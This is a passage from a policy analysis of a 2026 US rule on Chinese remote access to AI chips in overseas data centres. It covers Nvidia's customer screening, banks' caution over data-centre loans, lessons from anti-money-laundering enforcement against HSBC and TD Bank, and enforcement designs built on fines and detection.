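American companies also have an advantage abroad. The second main part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted from them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes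 as monthly.

The two license requirements combine as follows for customers above the threshold:

| Operator and location | Main customer | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | A Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | ByteDance | Yes | Yes, except for recommender systems |
| Oracle in Malaysia | An American developer | No, but the supplier reports | No |
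| Oracle in Malaysia | ByteDance | No, but the supplier reports | Yes, except for recommender systems |
| Japanese company in Japan | Tencent | No | Yes, except for recommender systems |
| Oracle in the United States | ByteDance | No | Apparently not |

A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers must therefore wait for a license that Oracle does not need. If it had a building ready for 10,000 H100s, it would lose about $64 million in rental income for every 90 days it waited, at November's market rate. Customers who need chips quickly have a reason to choose Oracle.

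The exemption depends on a company's nationality, not its size. Microsoft and CoreWeave, an American neocloud, both qualify, while a large Singaporean telecom company does not. But hyperscalers will probably gain the most, because they already have data centers and customers in the region.

One argument for the exemption is that American authorities can fine or prosecute an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. But Oracle, an American company, still rented to ByteDance, so it may need a license for much of its existing business in Southeast Asia even though it can import new chips freely.

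### Nvidia starts checking its customers' customers

After pressure from Washington, Nvidia began screening customers more strictly before the rule. In July 2026 it more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips, the Financial Times reported, citing three people. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) relays that Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers and increased its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Excluded companies could reapply if they made changes.

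In early November, Nvidia went further and required cloud companies signing new contracts to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to five people cited by the Financial Times. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that sales staff passed on the requirement verbally. Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny the limit at the time.

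This limit was far looser than the rule that followed. A data center with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, more than 60 times the number the rule now allows without a license. But the limit did address a provider's dependence on one customer, which the rule mostly ignores. Aolani's plans, for example, would have exceeded it by devoting about 96% of the company's hardware to ByteDance. Foreign cloud companies still expected the limit to lose them money. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a prediction that it would "definitely hurt business".

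CNBC reported on November 26, citing two people, that after the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips refused to supply neoclouds that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) points out in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that this refusal went beyond Nvidia's own limit. It was also stricter than the law, which allows up to 12 million TPP without a license.

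Nvidia then began asking neoclouds for lists of their customers, and the capacity each one needed, before allocating any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes The Information's report of the change. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. That condition is unrelated to China, and suggests that Nvidia wants the lists partly to keep its scarcest chips from sitting in warehouses.

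These lists resemble the KYC records that Commerce wanted in 2024, but they go to a supplier, not the government. They could be commercially sensitive, since they would show Nvidia which developers were expanding. A neocloud that wants chips has little choice but to hand over the lists.

### Why a chip maker would be stricter than a cloud provider

The difference comes mainly from what each company loses by refusing a customer. A neocloud that turns away ByteDance may lose most of its planned revenue, while Nvidia can turn away that neocloud and sell to the next company in line as long as chips are scarce. Nvidia also has more to lose from a serious violation, which could endanger its exports everywhere. It had already had to answer questions about its sales to Megaspeed. Its suppliers had also seen the danger earlier in 2026, when US prosecutors charged senior employees of the server maker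 Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China.

The sellers' complete ban on Chinese customers makes sense for similar reasons. A seller earns money once, when it delivers the chips, and gets no share of the rent. It can't easily check a year later whether a neocloud has 700 or 800 H100s working for a Chinese customer. A complete ban is simpler to put in a contract, and it's mostly the neocloud that loses lawful business.

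Nvidia's refusals may still become expensive. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the US rule could cut Nvidia's 2027 data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to Faisal. Jefferies evidently doubts that other buyers would take every chip at the same price, since the loss would then be close to zero. After the rule took effect, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for resale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month. That drop doesn't amount to a glut, but each refusal costs Nvidia more as the market weakens.

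Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion to its neocloud customers, though these depend on the operator finding finance, installing the equipment and getting Nvidia's approval. Like Google with its guarantees, Nvidia would therefore have a financial reason to want their data centers full in a glut.

Nvidia would most likely relax the limit if Washington lost interest in it. The company sold chips to operators with Chinese tenants for years, and the Financial Times's sources described the November limit as the first of its kind. Nvidia responded to that report by arguing that American AI infrastructure must win "worldwide", which suggests it doesn't want to turn customers away. It gave the instruction orally and could withdraw it just as quietly. A cloud provider has no published standard to rely on and, apart from reapplying, no obvious way to challenge a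 refusal.

### Banks become cautious

The rule also frightened lenders. Bloomberg reported on November 25 that delays, extra checks or missing lenders were affecting four loans to Asian data center operators, worth $7.8 billion in total. Faisal gives details of three:

- Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance among others, wants $6.6 billion. Some lenders held off while they investigated further.
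- Aolani wants $480 million. Five lenders discussed pulling out.
- Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba and others, wants $372 million. One bank decided not to take part.

Bridge's loan alone accounts for about 85% of the total. Nobody had reported a cancellation, but bankers in Singapore expected loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months, and a delay can seriously harm an operator that has promised a building by a certain date.

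A lender has a strong reason to care who rents the chips. Suppose, with invented terms, that a bank lends Aolani the full $480 million and earns three percentage points more than its own cost of borrowing, or $14.4 million a year. If Aolani lost ByteDance and defaulted, and the bank recovered only 60% of its money, it would lose $192 million. A 7.5% annual chance of that loss would wipe out the bank's profit. Any lender faces a similar imbalance, because it can lose much of the loan but earns only interest if ByteDance stays, while Aolani's owners keep the gains.

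The banks can also act before a regulator does. Citigroup and JPMorgan put a clause in Bridge's loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let lenders declare a default if it violates them. The law firm Katten told clients that the main risk was a data center's mix of customers, not its location, and advised lenders to write export-control checks into their loan documents.

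Such a clause falls short of screening, because it gives Bridge a reason to check its tenants but does not require the banks to verify the results. The banks might also hesitate to use it, because demanding early repayment could cause the collapse they fear. They have the most power before they lend the money, since afterwards they need the tenant's rent as much as the operator does. If Bridge had already spent the $6.6 billion, its lenders would have good reason to hope that ByteDance was allowed to stay.

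Banks may nonetheless stay cautious longer than Nvidia. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote on November 24 that operators and lenders would probably remain careful about new projects even if the government reversed the rule immediately. Nvidia can reconsider with each shipment, but loans last for years, so a bank has to consider what a future administration might do.

### What critics doubt

Supporters in Congress see the rule as overdue. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called it "an important step" in keeping chips out of the wrong hands. Critics have raised concerns about evasion, enforcement and the effect on lawful business.

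Closing the rental route may make smuggling more profitable, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent in Malaysia may be willing to pay more to have chips brought to China. Even before the rule, the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The chips now on resale could make smuggling easier, because each new sale gives a smuggler another chance to pose as an ordinary buyer. In the five named countries, a resale generally needs a license unless the buyer is American, which may be one reason Asian data centers have started courting American buyers.

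The government has also not explained how it will know whether the rule is working. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no evidence for choosing each of the five countries and did not show that new license requirements would help more than better enforcement of the old ones. This criticism is reasonable, because if smugglers already ignore one license requirement, a second may mainly burden companies that would have obeyed the first.

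BIS plans to punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. This could make the Malaysian government more willing to inspect data centers. But the penalties could hurt every company in the country, even if only one operator was dishonest.

It is also unclear who will interpret the rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to answer companies' questions about wording it did not write.

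Commerce may also be less available to answer companies' questions. In *Mind the Gap*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies shortly before the rule came out, Powers (2026) warned that the department was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which adds to the burden of compliance. A company that cannot find out exactly what the rule allows has good reason to be more cautious than the rule requires. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before it took effect. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 letters may now wonder how far they can trust future official assurances.

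The rule has already disrupted some lawful business. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal cites. Even a Thai hospital with no connection to China would have had to wait for servers. A Chinese carmaker's Malaysian subsidiary could lawfully rent 50 H100s, but not from a neocloud whose supplier bans all Chinese tenants.

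A complete ban can also discourage the checks it depends on. Suppose a neocloud suspects that a Singaporean customer has a hidden Chinese parent company. If it investigates and confirms this, it must give up the customer or risk its supply of chips. If it doesn't investigate, it can put the Singaporean name on the list it sends to Nvidia and receive its chips. The due diligence duty makes this risky, but only if Nvidia or BIS checks who owns the customer.

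## What did anti-money-laundering rules get banks to do?

The 2024 cloud proposal took much of its approach from banking rules. American banks have had to keep records on their customers since 1970, and were later required to verify customers' identities and report suspicious ones. They spend heavily on this work and file millions of reports a year. But some of the largest banks have underfunded the departments responsible, which bring in no revenue, and paid billions of dollars in penalties when the government found out.

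### How the duties grew

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules make banks identify customers, watch transactions and report suspicious ones. In the United States, the rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces the act's history. Congress passed it after hearing that powerful people and companies were using secret foreign accounts to get around American law. The act made banks keep records that investigators could obtain later, and report any cash transaction above $10,000. The banking industry and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the act, but the Supreme Court upheld it. Congress has never raised the $10,000 threshold, so inflation has pushed more transactions above it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these cash reports, says it received 20.5 million of them in fiscal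 2024.

Launderers soon learned to split large deposits into smaller ones to stay below the reporting threshold. Congress banned the practice in the 1980s, but a known threshold remained easy to dodge. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that this weakness led to the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996. A SAR is a confidential report that a bank files when it suspects a transaction is linked to crime. The rules leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn exactly how to avoid a report.

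A 1992 law protected banks from being sued by the customers they reported, and the Patriot Act of 2001 strengthened that protection. A bank must also keep the report secret from the customer. Cloud providers have no such protection, and the Stored Communications Act may prevent them from volunteering customer records. Their reports would also have been hard to keep secret under the 2024 proposal, which would have forced them to ask customers for much of what they reported.

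The Patriot Act also made banks verify the identity of new customers through a Customer Identification Program. Banks had fought such duties for years, but they accepted them without much resistance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act also let the Treasury impose "special measures" on foreign banks and countries. Commerce's cloud proposal adopted both the program and the special measures by name. In 2016 FinCEN required banks to identify the owners of many corporate customers as well.

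Judge and Kashyap describe this history as "a largely one-way ratchet", in which Congress added duties as it learned of gaps or reacted to a crisis. The cloud industry's objections in 2024 resemble those the banks made before 2001, but no shock comparable to the one in 2001 has overridden them.

### Examiners, charters and personal liability

Banks comply partly because regulators inspect them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently assigned to the largest ones and regularly inspects the rest. Judge and Kashyap compare banks with money services businesses, such as firms that wire cash abroad. These businesses have had similar duties since the 1990s, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supervises them, and its oversight outside tax matters appears to be weak. Banks invest more in compliance and seem to comply better.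 Rare enforcement probably also explains why most cryptocurrency companies apparently did not comply for years after FinCEN told them in 2013 that the rules applied to them.

These comparisons are rough, because banks differ from money transmitters in many other ways. Better evidence comes from an Italian study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which compared changes in reporting at banks after an inspection with changes at other banks. Inspected banks reported more suspicious transactions, especially when the authorities then took some action. The extra reports were not just low-quality ones.

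A bank also needs a charter, the license that lets it operate. Under the 1992 law, regulators must consider withdrawing a bank's charter if it is convicted of money laundering. This threat is hard to carry out against a large bank because closing one would hurt millions of depositors. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money and kept its charter.

FinCEN can also fine individual employees for willful violations, which in civil cases include reckless disregard and willful blindness. This should matter even to a manager who expects to leave before the bank is fined. But senior executives have seldom been charged over weak controls, so the threat may influence compliance officers more than the executives who set the budget.

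### HSBC's staffing freeze

HSBC's American bank already knew that its controls were poor, because from 2003 to 2006 it had operated under an agreement with its regulators to improve them. A year after the agreement ended, senior executives froze the size of the anti-money-laundering department to raise the bank's return on equity, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as true. When the department's director left, the bank added the job to another executive's duties.

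By March 2008, four HSBC employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month about suspicious wire transfers, which left about three minutes for each. The bank kept the number of alerts down by exempting most customers in countries it rated as low or medium risk, and it gave Mexico its lowest risk rating despite repeated official warnings about drug money. Over four years, more than $200 trillion in wire transfers bypassed its automated checks.

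Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC. In December 2012 the bank agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. These payments, about $1.9 billion in total, also covered violations of US sanctions. HSBC replaced almost all its senior management and took back bonuses from its most senior anti-money-laundering and compliance officers. But it avoided a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if a company keeps its promises.

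The whole group made $21.9 billion before tax in 2011, so the penalty cost it about a month's profit. It is fairer to compare the penalty with what HSBC saved on staff. By the time of the settlement, the bank had about 430 people reviewing wire alerts. If each cost $100,000 a year, doing without the extra 426 saved about $43 million a year, or $170 million over four years. The penalty was 11 times that, so on these figures full staffing would have saved money on average if the chance of getting caught was above 9%.

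But HSBC's managers had little reason to expect such a penalty in 2007. Takáts lists fines of $24 million to $50 million for banks that failed to file SARs in 2004 and 2005. Saving $170 million would have been worth a $50 million fine even if the bank was certain to get caught.

### TD Bank's flat budget

The size of HSBC's penalty should have changed that calculation for other banks. TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, had its own warning in 2013, when FinCEN fined it for failing to report a Ponzi scheme, but it then left its controls unchanged for most of a decade.

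The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) says that TD's senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which barred budgets from rising from year to year even as the bank grew. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that the bank knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers" on anti-money-laundering work. Two of the managers in charge listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual reviews. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

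TD's flat budget caused several failures that made one another worse. By 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review, and its global head of AML responded partly by looking for ways to make reviews less thorough. TD began upgrading its monitoring software in late 2016 and expected to finish within a year, but it was short of staff and money and refused a request for more computer memory because of the cost. The upgrade took until December 2019, and TD didn't add or change any monitoring rules until then. It then decided to replace the software and froze the rules again. Meanwhile it launched products such as Zelle, a payment service, without adequate monitoring.

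From 2018 to April 2024, TD's automated system did not check 92% of the bank's transactions. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* reports that the unchecked transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Most of that money was surely legitimate, but three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and one of them gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards. "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," one TD manager wrote to another in an email quoted by Fortune (2024).

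After investigators arrived, TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, which suggests that TD had chosen to be short of staff before then.

In October 2024 TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four agencies. That was about 16 months of profit for its American bank at the 2023 rate, a far larger penalty relative to profit than HSBC's. Spread over the roughly ten years of misconduct, it comes to $310 million a year. If proper controls would have cost over $310 million a year more than TD was already spending, keeping the budget flat saved money even after the penalties. FinCEN says TD underinvested "by substantial sums" but gives no figure.

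The OCC also capped the assets of TD's American banks, which limited the growth that the flat budget had helped to pay for. Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a law firm's blog, said the cap might eventually hurt TD's value more than the fines, and noted that the OCC could lower it if TD was slow to fix its problems. If the American banks would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, with profits growing at the same rate, the cap would cost them about $1.8 billion over five years, and more each year it lasted.

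### The "crying wolf" problem

Some banks report too little, but others may report too much. Takáts's model explains why a bank might over-report even if it doesn't want to annoy its customers or waste investigators' time.

In the model, a bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect signal about each transaction. It then decides whether to file a report. The government can't see how suspicious the bank found a transaction, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank reported it. The government fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank did not report, but does not fine it for false alarms.

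In an example with invented numbers, a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. Its monitoring is right 90% of the time, so it flags 90 of the laundering transactions and, by mistake, 990 honest ones. Monitoring costs $1 per transaction and a report costs $50. The government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering, a rate the example holds fixed to simplify the model.

A flagged transaction has a one-in-12 chance of being laundering. An unflagged one has a chance of about one in 900, because ten launderers remain among 8,920 transactions. Reporting an unflagged transaction still makes sense for the bank if the expected fine is above $50:

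1/892 × 10% × fine > $50

This is true when the fine exceeds about $446,000. The bank then reports everyone.

| Fine for each unreported case | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $7,100 | Does not monitor or report | No reports |
| $7,100 to $446,000 | Reports the 1,080 flagged transactions | 8.3% |
| Above $446,000 | Reports all 10,000 | 1% |

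If investigators have time for 500 cases, they will find about 42 launderers when the bank reports selectively, but only about five when it reports everyone. Five is also what they would find by picking transactions at random. The highest fine therefore produces no more convictions than having no reports, and the bank still has to pay for monitoring and paperwork.

Better policing can increase needless reporting. If the government uncovered 20% of unreported laundering, the bank would start reporting everyone at a fine of $223,000. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as investigators try harder, and that a fee for each report might discourage needless ones. A $50 fee would double the cost of reporting in this example. At the original detection rate, the fine could then rise to about $892,000 before the bank reported everyone.

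In the model, banks are honest informants who respond sensibly to fines. HSBC and TD don't fit that description, because both avoided generating alerts. A bank can also file weak reports on the accounts it monitors while filing none on those it doesn't.

### Millions of reports

The number of SARs has grown roughly as the model predicts. Banks and other businesses filed just over 60,000 in 1996, 280,000 in 2002 and 1.7 million in 2014, according to Judge and Kashyap. They filed 4.1 million in 2025, including 2.19 million from banks and credit unions, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). FinCEN's yearly summaries give higher totals. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* (2026) puts the fiscal 2025 total at 4.8 million, or more than 13,000 a day.

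Takáts pointed out that prosecutions for money laundering had fallen in the United States while fines and reports rose. But the increase in reports doesn't prove that banks are filing needless ones. Congress and FinCEN extended the duty to report to more kinds of business, fraud may have increased, and software detects more of it. The Italian inspections also led to more reports, and not all of the additional reports were bad. Judge and Kashyap think the available data are not enough to settle the question.

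The number of reports that investigators use is also uncertain, partly because the law restricts what investigators can say about them. The best-known figure comes from a 2018 survey of large banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, which found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of SARs. The banks had an interest in showing that the system was wasteful. They also could count only the cases in which investigators contacted them, and investigators can search the database without telling the bank.

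Investigators value the database as a whole, which can be useful in most investigations even if most of its entries never matter. The IRS reports that in fiscal 2025 almost 89% of its criminal investigations had bank filings on the main suspect, though only 11.7% began with one. Many suspects would have a filing by chance, because millions of SARs and cash reports arrive every year. In an earlier survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, 72% of staff at six agencies had used such reports in existing investigations.

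### Costs, de-risking and results

Financial companies spent $274 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, up from $214 billion two years before, according to a LexisNexis survey that Judge and Kashyap cite. Writing suspicious activity reports (SARs) is probably a small part of this. FinCEN once estimated that a SAR takes between half an hour and three hours, so 4.8 million of them would take at most about 14 million hours, or a year of full-time work for some 7,000 people. Most of the money presumably goes on checking customers and clearing false alerts.

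Some banks de-risk, which means they drop whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. The GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks along the Mexican border had recently closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers may have been criminals, so the figure doesn't show how many honest people lost their accounts. But a shop that handles a lot of cash might earn a bank $300 a year, and two long reviews could use that up, so the bank would have a clear incentive to close the account even if the shop were honest. FinCEN encourages banks to consider closer monitoring or limits on services before they close an account, but these measures cost more than closing it.

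Banks have been slower to drop some large and suspicious accounts. Customers whom TD had already decided to drop received more than $5 billion, an average of over $250,000 each, before it closed their accounts. The delays were mainly due to understaffing. At HSBC's Mexican affiliate, business executives repeatedly overruled the anti-money-laundering committee when it wanted to close accounts. A senior compliance officer complained that the committee was approving risks "merely because someone on the business side writes a nice letter".

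The system recovers very little criminal money. The United Nations put the share at 0.2% in 2011, and Europol's 2016 estimate was 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a prominent critic, argued in 2020 that AML policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

Estimates like these rest on guesses about the total amount of criminal money, as Judge and Kashyap point out. They also miss deterrence. If the rules frightened off every launderer, there would be nothing to seize and the recovery rate would look terrible. Judge and Kashyap still call the system's performance on this measure "abysmal", though they have no doubt that it deters some crime and helps the police. Their assessment seems fair. The rules have made banks collect a great deal of information but have affected crime much less than their cost would suggest.

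### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

The US has recently loosened some of these rules. In March 2025 FinCEN suspended a requirement for American companies to tell the government who owns them, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Banks lost a database they had hoped to use for their own checks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. Cloud providers would lack the same data under Egan and Heim's scheme, which relied on checking customers' owners against government registries.

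In April and July 2026, bank regulators proposed to focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In October, FinCEN dropped two proposed rules on cryptocurrency (Pape, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, 2026). In November, it proposed that banks no longer recheck a company's owners each time the company opens another account. FinCEN estimates that corporate customers open about 5.46 million accounts a year (Gayed, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, 2026).

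Regulators present these changes as a way to focus on serious risks, and Morrison Foerster notes that enforcement agencies still pursue willful misconduct. Fewer routine checks could reduce the waste that Takáts described. But a bank that expects regulators to overlook small failures has less reason to fix them early, and TD's failures began with unmonitored transactions and unfilled jobs. That same month, the government tightened its rules for cloud computing, when its remote-access rule required data centers to investigate their customers' owners.

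### How closely clouds resemble banks

No agency routinely inspects cloud providers to see whether they know their customers. The 2024 proposal relied mainly on annual certifications, and the remote-access rule relies on due diligence that BIS may or may not check. In this respect, clouds are closer to money services businesses than to banks. HSBC and TD had examiners and still failed, so their cases may give too favorable a picture of what to expect from clouds. Inspecting clouds would be easier in one way, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, while about 324,000 financial institutions and other filers report to FinCEN.

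Access to advanced chips is a cloud provider's nearest equivalent to a bank's charter, since it needs no charter to operate in the United States. An operator in Malaysia cannot grow if it loses its American supply, and it can lose its landlord or its loans if it is blacklisted, as lenders' nervousness about Asian data centers showed in November 2026. Those losses threaten a neocloud more than a fine does. A hyperscaler could lose export privileges too, but the government would probably hesitate to cripple one because it depends on the largest clouds much as it does on the largest banks.

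Banks and cloud providers lack similar information about their customers. A bank knows the amount of a payment and the account it goes to but has to guess whether the money is criminal, much as a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long but has to guess what the customer is training. Both also serve middlemen whose customers they may not know. HSBC's American bank handled transfers for foreign banks without knowing those banks' customers, and a cloud provider may not know who rents from its resellers. American law requires banks to investigate the foreign banks they serve, but HSBC's policy was to exempt its own affiliates, and much of the drug money came in through its Mexican affiliate.

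A training-run report triggered by a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, is more like the $10,000 cash report than a SAR, because the provider has to count operations but need not judge anyone's motives. TD's record suggests that companies find this kind of duty easier. The bank filed nearly 2,000 cash reports on one supposed travel agency, covering more than $85 million, but failed to file SARs on the same activity. But TD filed thousands of cash reports late and over a thousand with errors, so a simple rule does not guarantee timely or accurate reports. A threshold also gives customers a reason to split cash deposits or training runs to stay below it.

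Crying wolf is also much less of a danger for training-run reports, because there would be so few. BIS expected its September 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. If each trained five models above the threshold in a year, the government would receive 75 reports. Even if nervous providers reported every large customer and the total rose to 500, officials could read them all. Takáts's argument depends on investigators having too many reports to follow up, which would happen if the government set a very low threshold, or asked providers to report any customer whose model might help hackers, as the 2024 proposal came close to doing.

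Over-compliance in screening is more likely, and has probably begun. In November 2026, sellers of Nvidia chips de-risked by refusing to supply neoclouds that had any Chinese tenants, even lawful ones.

Having few large customers could also keep a cloud provider's fines low, because bank-style fines become large only if a company breaks the rule repeatedly. FinCEN could fine TD up to $69,733 for each day its AML program was inadequate, or about $315 million from 2012 to May 2024. It could add up to $278,937 for each of the thousands of SARs that TD failed to file properly. A cloud provider that hid its one large training customer might commit a single violation, and a bank-style fine for one report would be tiny compared with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

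The greatest difference between the banks and cloud providers is the size of the customer. HSBC and TD mostly broke the rules to save on the staff and software needed for checks, and no single launderer mattered much to their profits. A cloud provider can easily afford the checks, but it is tempted to protect the profit from a customer such as OpenAI, which brought Microsoft $10 billion in one quarter, or ByteDance, on which Aolani staked its expansion. The banks' record therefore probably understates how hard it would be to make a neocloud give up its main tenant. It is a better guide to how a hyperscaler might treat its thousands of smaller foreign accounts, where checking is dull and expensive and each customer brings in little.

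Customers of banks and cloud providers can take their business abroad. The United States limited this in banking by pressing other countries to adopt similar rules, which it could do because so much of the world's business runs through dollars and American banks. It worked partly through the Financial Action Task Force, an international body founded in 1989 that assesses each country's controls. Laundering still moves to places with weaker rules, according to research by the economist Alessandro Peri and colleagues, as described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026).

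Cloud computing has no equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force. American chips give the US government influence similar to what it gets from the dollar, and the remote-access rule is its first broad attempt to use chips this way. That influence is strongest over large developers, because a customer who rents one server can switch to a foreign provider more easily than a launderer can open a new bank account.

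## Which rule designs would make enforcement worth a provider's while?

In the earlier formula, screening pays when *q*(*dF* − *m*) exceeds *c*. The government can do little about *q*, the chance that a customer is prohibited, or *m*, the profit from serving such a customer. Most proposals therefore try to raise *d*, the chance of detection, or *F*, the loss if caught, or to lower *c*, the cost of checking.

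| Design | What it changes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Raises *d*, because the government need not prove what the provider knew | Providers drop customers they cannot fully check |
| Fines tied to revenue | Raises *F* | A small company cannot pay |
| Legal protection | Removes the risk of lawsuits over reports and refusals | Providers refuse or report people carelessly |
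| Outside examiners | Raises *d* | There are too few, or they announce their visits |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Raises *d* | Investigators have no time for the tips |
| Shared screening | Lowers *c* | One mistake reaches every provider |
| Chip supply tied to checks | Raises *F* | Chips become plentiful |
| Duties for very large customers only | Lowers total checking costs | Customers split their work |

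### Doubling the fine or the chance of detection

Take the earlier customer, who is worth $20 million in profit and has a 5% chance of being prohibited. Checking costs $200,000, the chance of detection is 20%, and getting caught costs the provider $80 million. The earlier examples left out one cost, which is that a customer whose contract the provider cancels may sue. If such claims cost an average of $4 million per refusal, the gain from screening is:

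*q*(*dF* − *m* − $4 million) − *c*

| Rule | Expected penalty | Gain from screening |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $16 million | −$600,000 |
| Loss if caught doubled to $160 million | $32 million | $200,000 |
| Chance of detection doubled to 40% | $32 million | $200,000 |
| Either doubling, plus a protected right to refuse | $32 million | $400,000 |
| A protected right to refuse alone | $16 million | −$400,000 |

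Doubling the fine and doubling the chance of detection have the same effect on a risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about its average profit, because each doubles the expected penalty. After either change, a law that blocked the lawsuits would double the provider's gain. On its own, that law would achieve little, because the provider would still give up $20 million in profit to avoid an expected penalty of $16 million.

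Real companies can differ from this model in how much they can pay and how they view risk. A neocloud worth $100 million cannot lose more than that, so doubling the fine raises its expected penalty only to $20 million, and screening still loses $400,000. Doubling the chance of detection would still double the expected penalty. A cautious company that can pay the whole fine might respond more to the larger fine, because a 20% risk of losing $160 million is more frightening than a 40% risk of losing $80 million.

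Managers may also care about how soon a penalty comes. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has little reason to fear a huge fine in year five, but inspections could uncover the violation before then. Better detection therefore looks like a stronger choice than larger fines for neoclouds, and probably for badly supervised sales teams at hyperscalers too. It also costs the government much more, because it requires paying for more investigators, while Congress can double a fine just by changing a number.

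### Liability without proof of knowledge

The knowledge standard in the November 2026 rule rewards providers for not asking questions. Strict liability would make a provider responsible regardless of what it knew. In the earlier example of a $300 million loss, a provider could no longer cut its expected penalty from $60 million to $15 million by staying ignorant.

The change might matter less in practice than on paper. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil fines without evidence of knowledge. If BIS remained reluctant, providers would still benefit from not asking about their customers' activities.

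Strict liability also punishes honest mistakes. If checks catch 60% of prohibited customers, a customer who passes still has about a 2% chance of being prohibited. With a possible loss of $300 million and a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is about $1.2 million per customer. A provider would accept this for a customer worth $20 million, but it would turn away one worth $1 million, even if the customer looked honest. Small companies from countries with poor ownership records would suffer most.

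A compromise would be to excuse providers that can prove they made a specified set of checks. The provider, which holds the records, would bear the burden of proof, and not asking customers for information would become its riskiest choice. But a shell company could learn from any published list which checks it has to pass.

### Larger fines

Peters, the head of export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wants higher fines. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), Peters told a House subcommittee that current penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The maximum civil fine per violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*.

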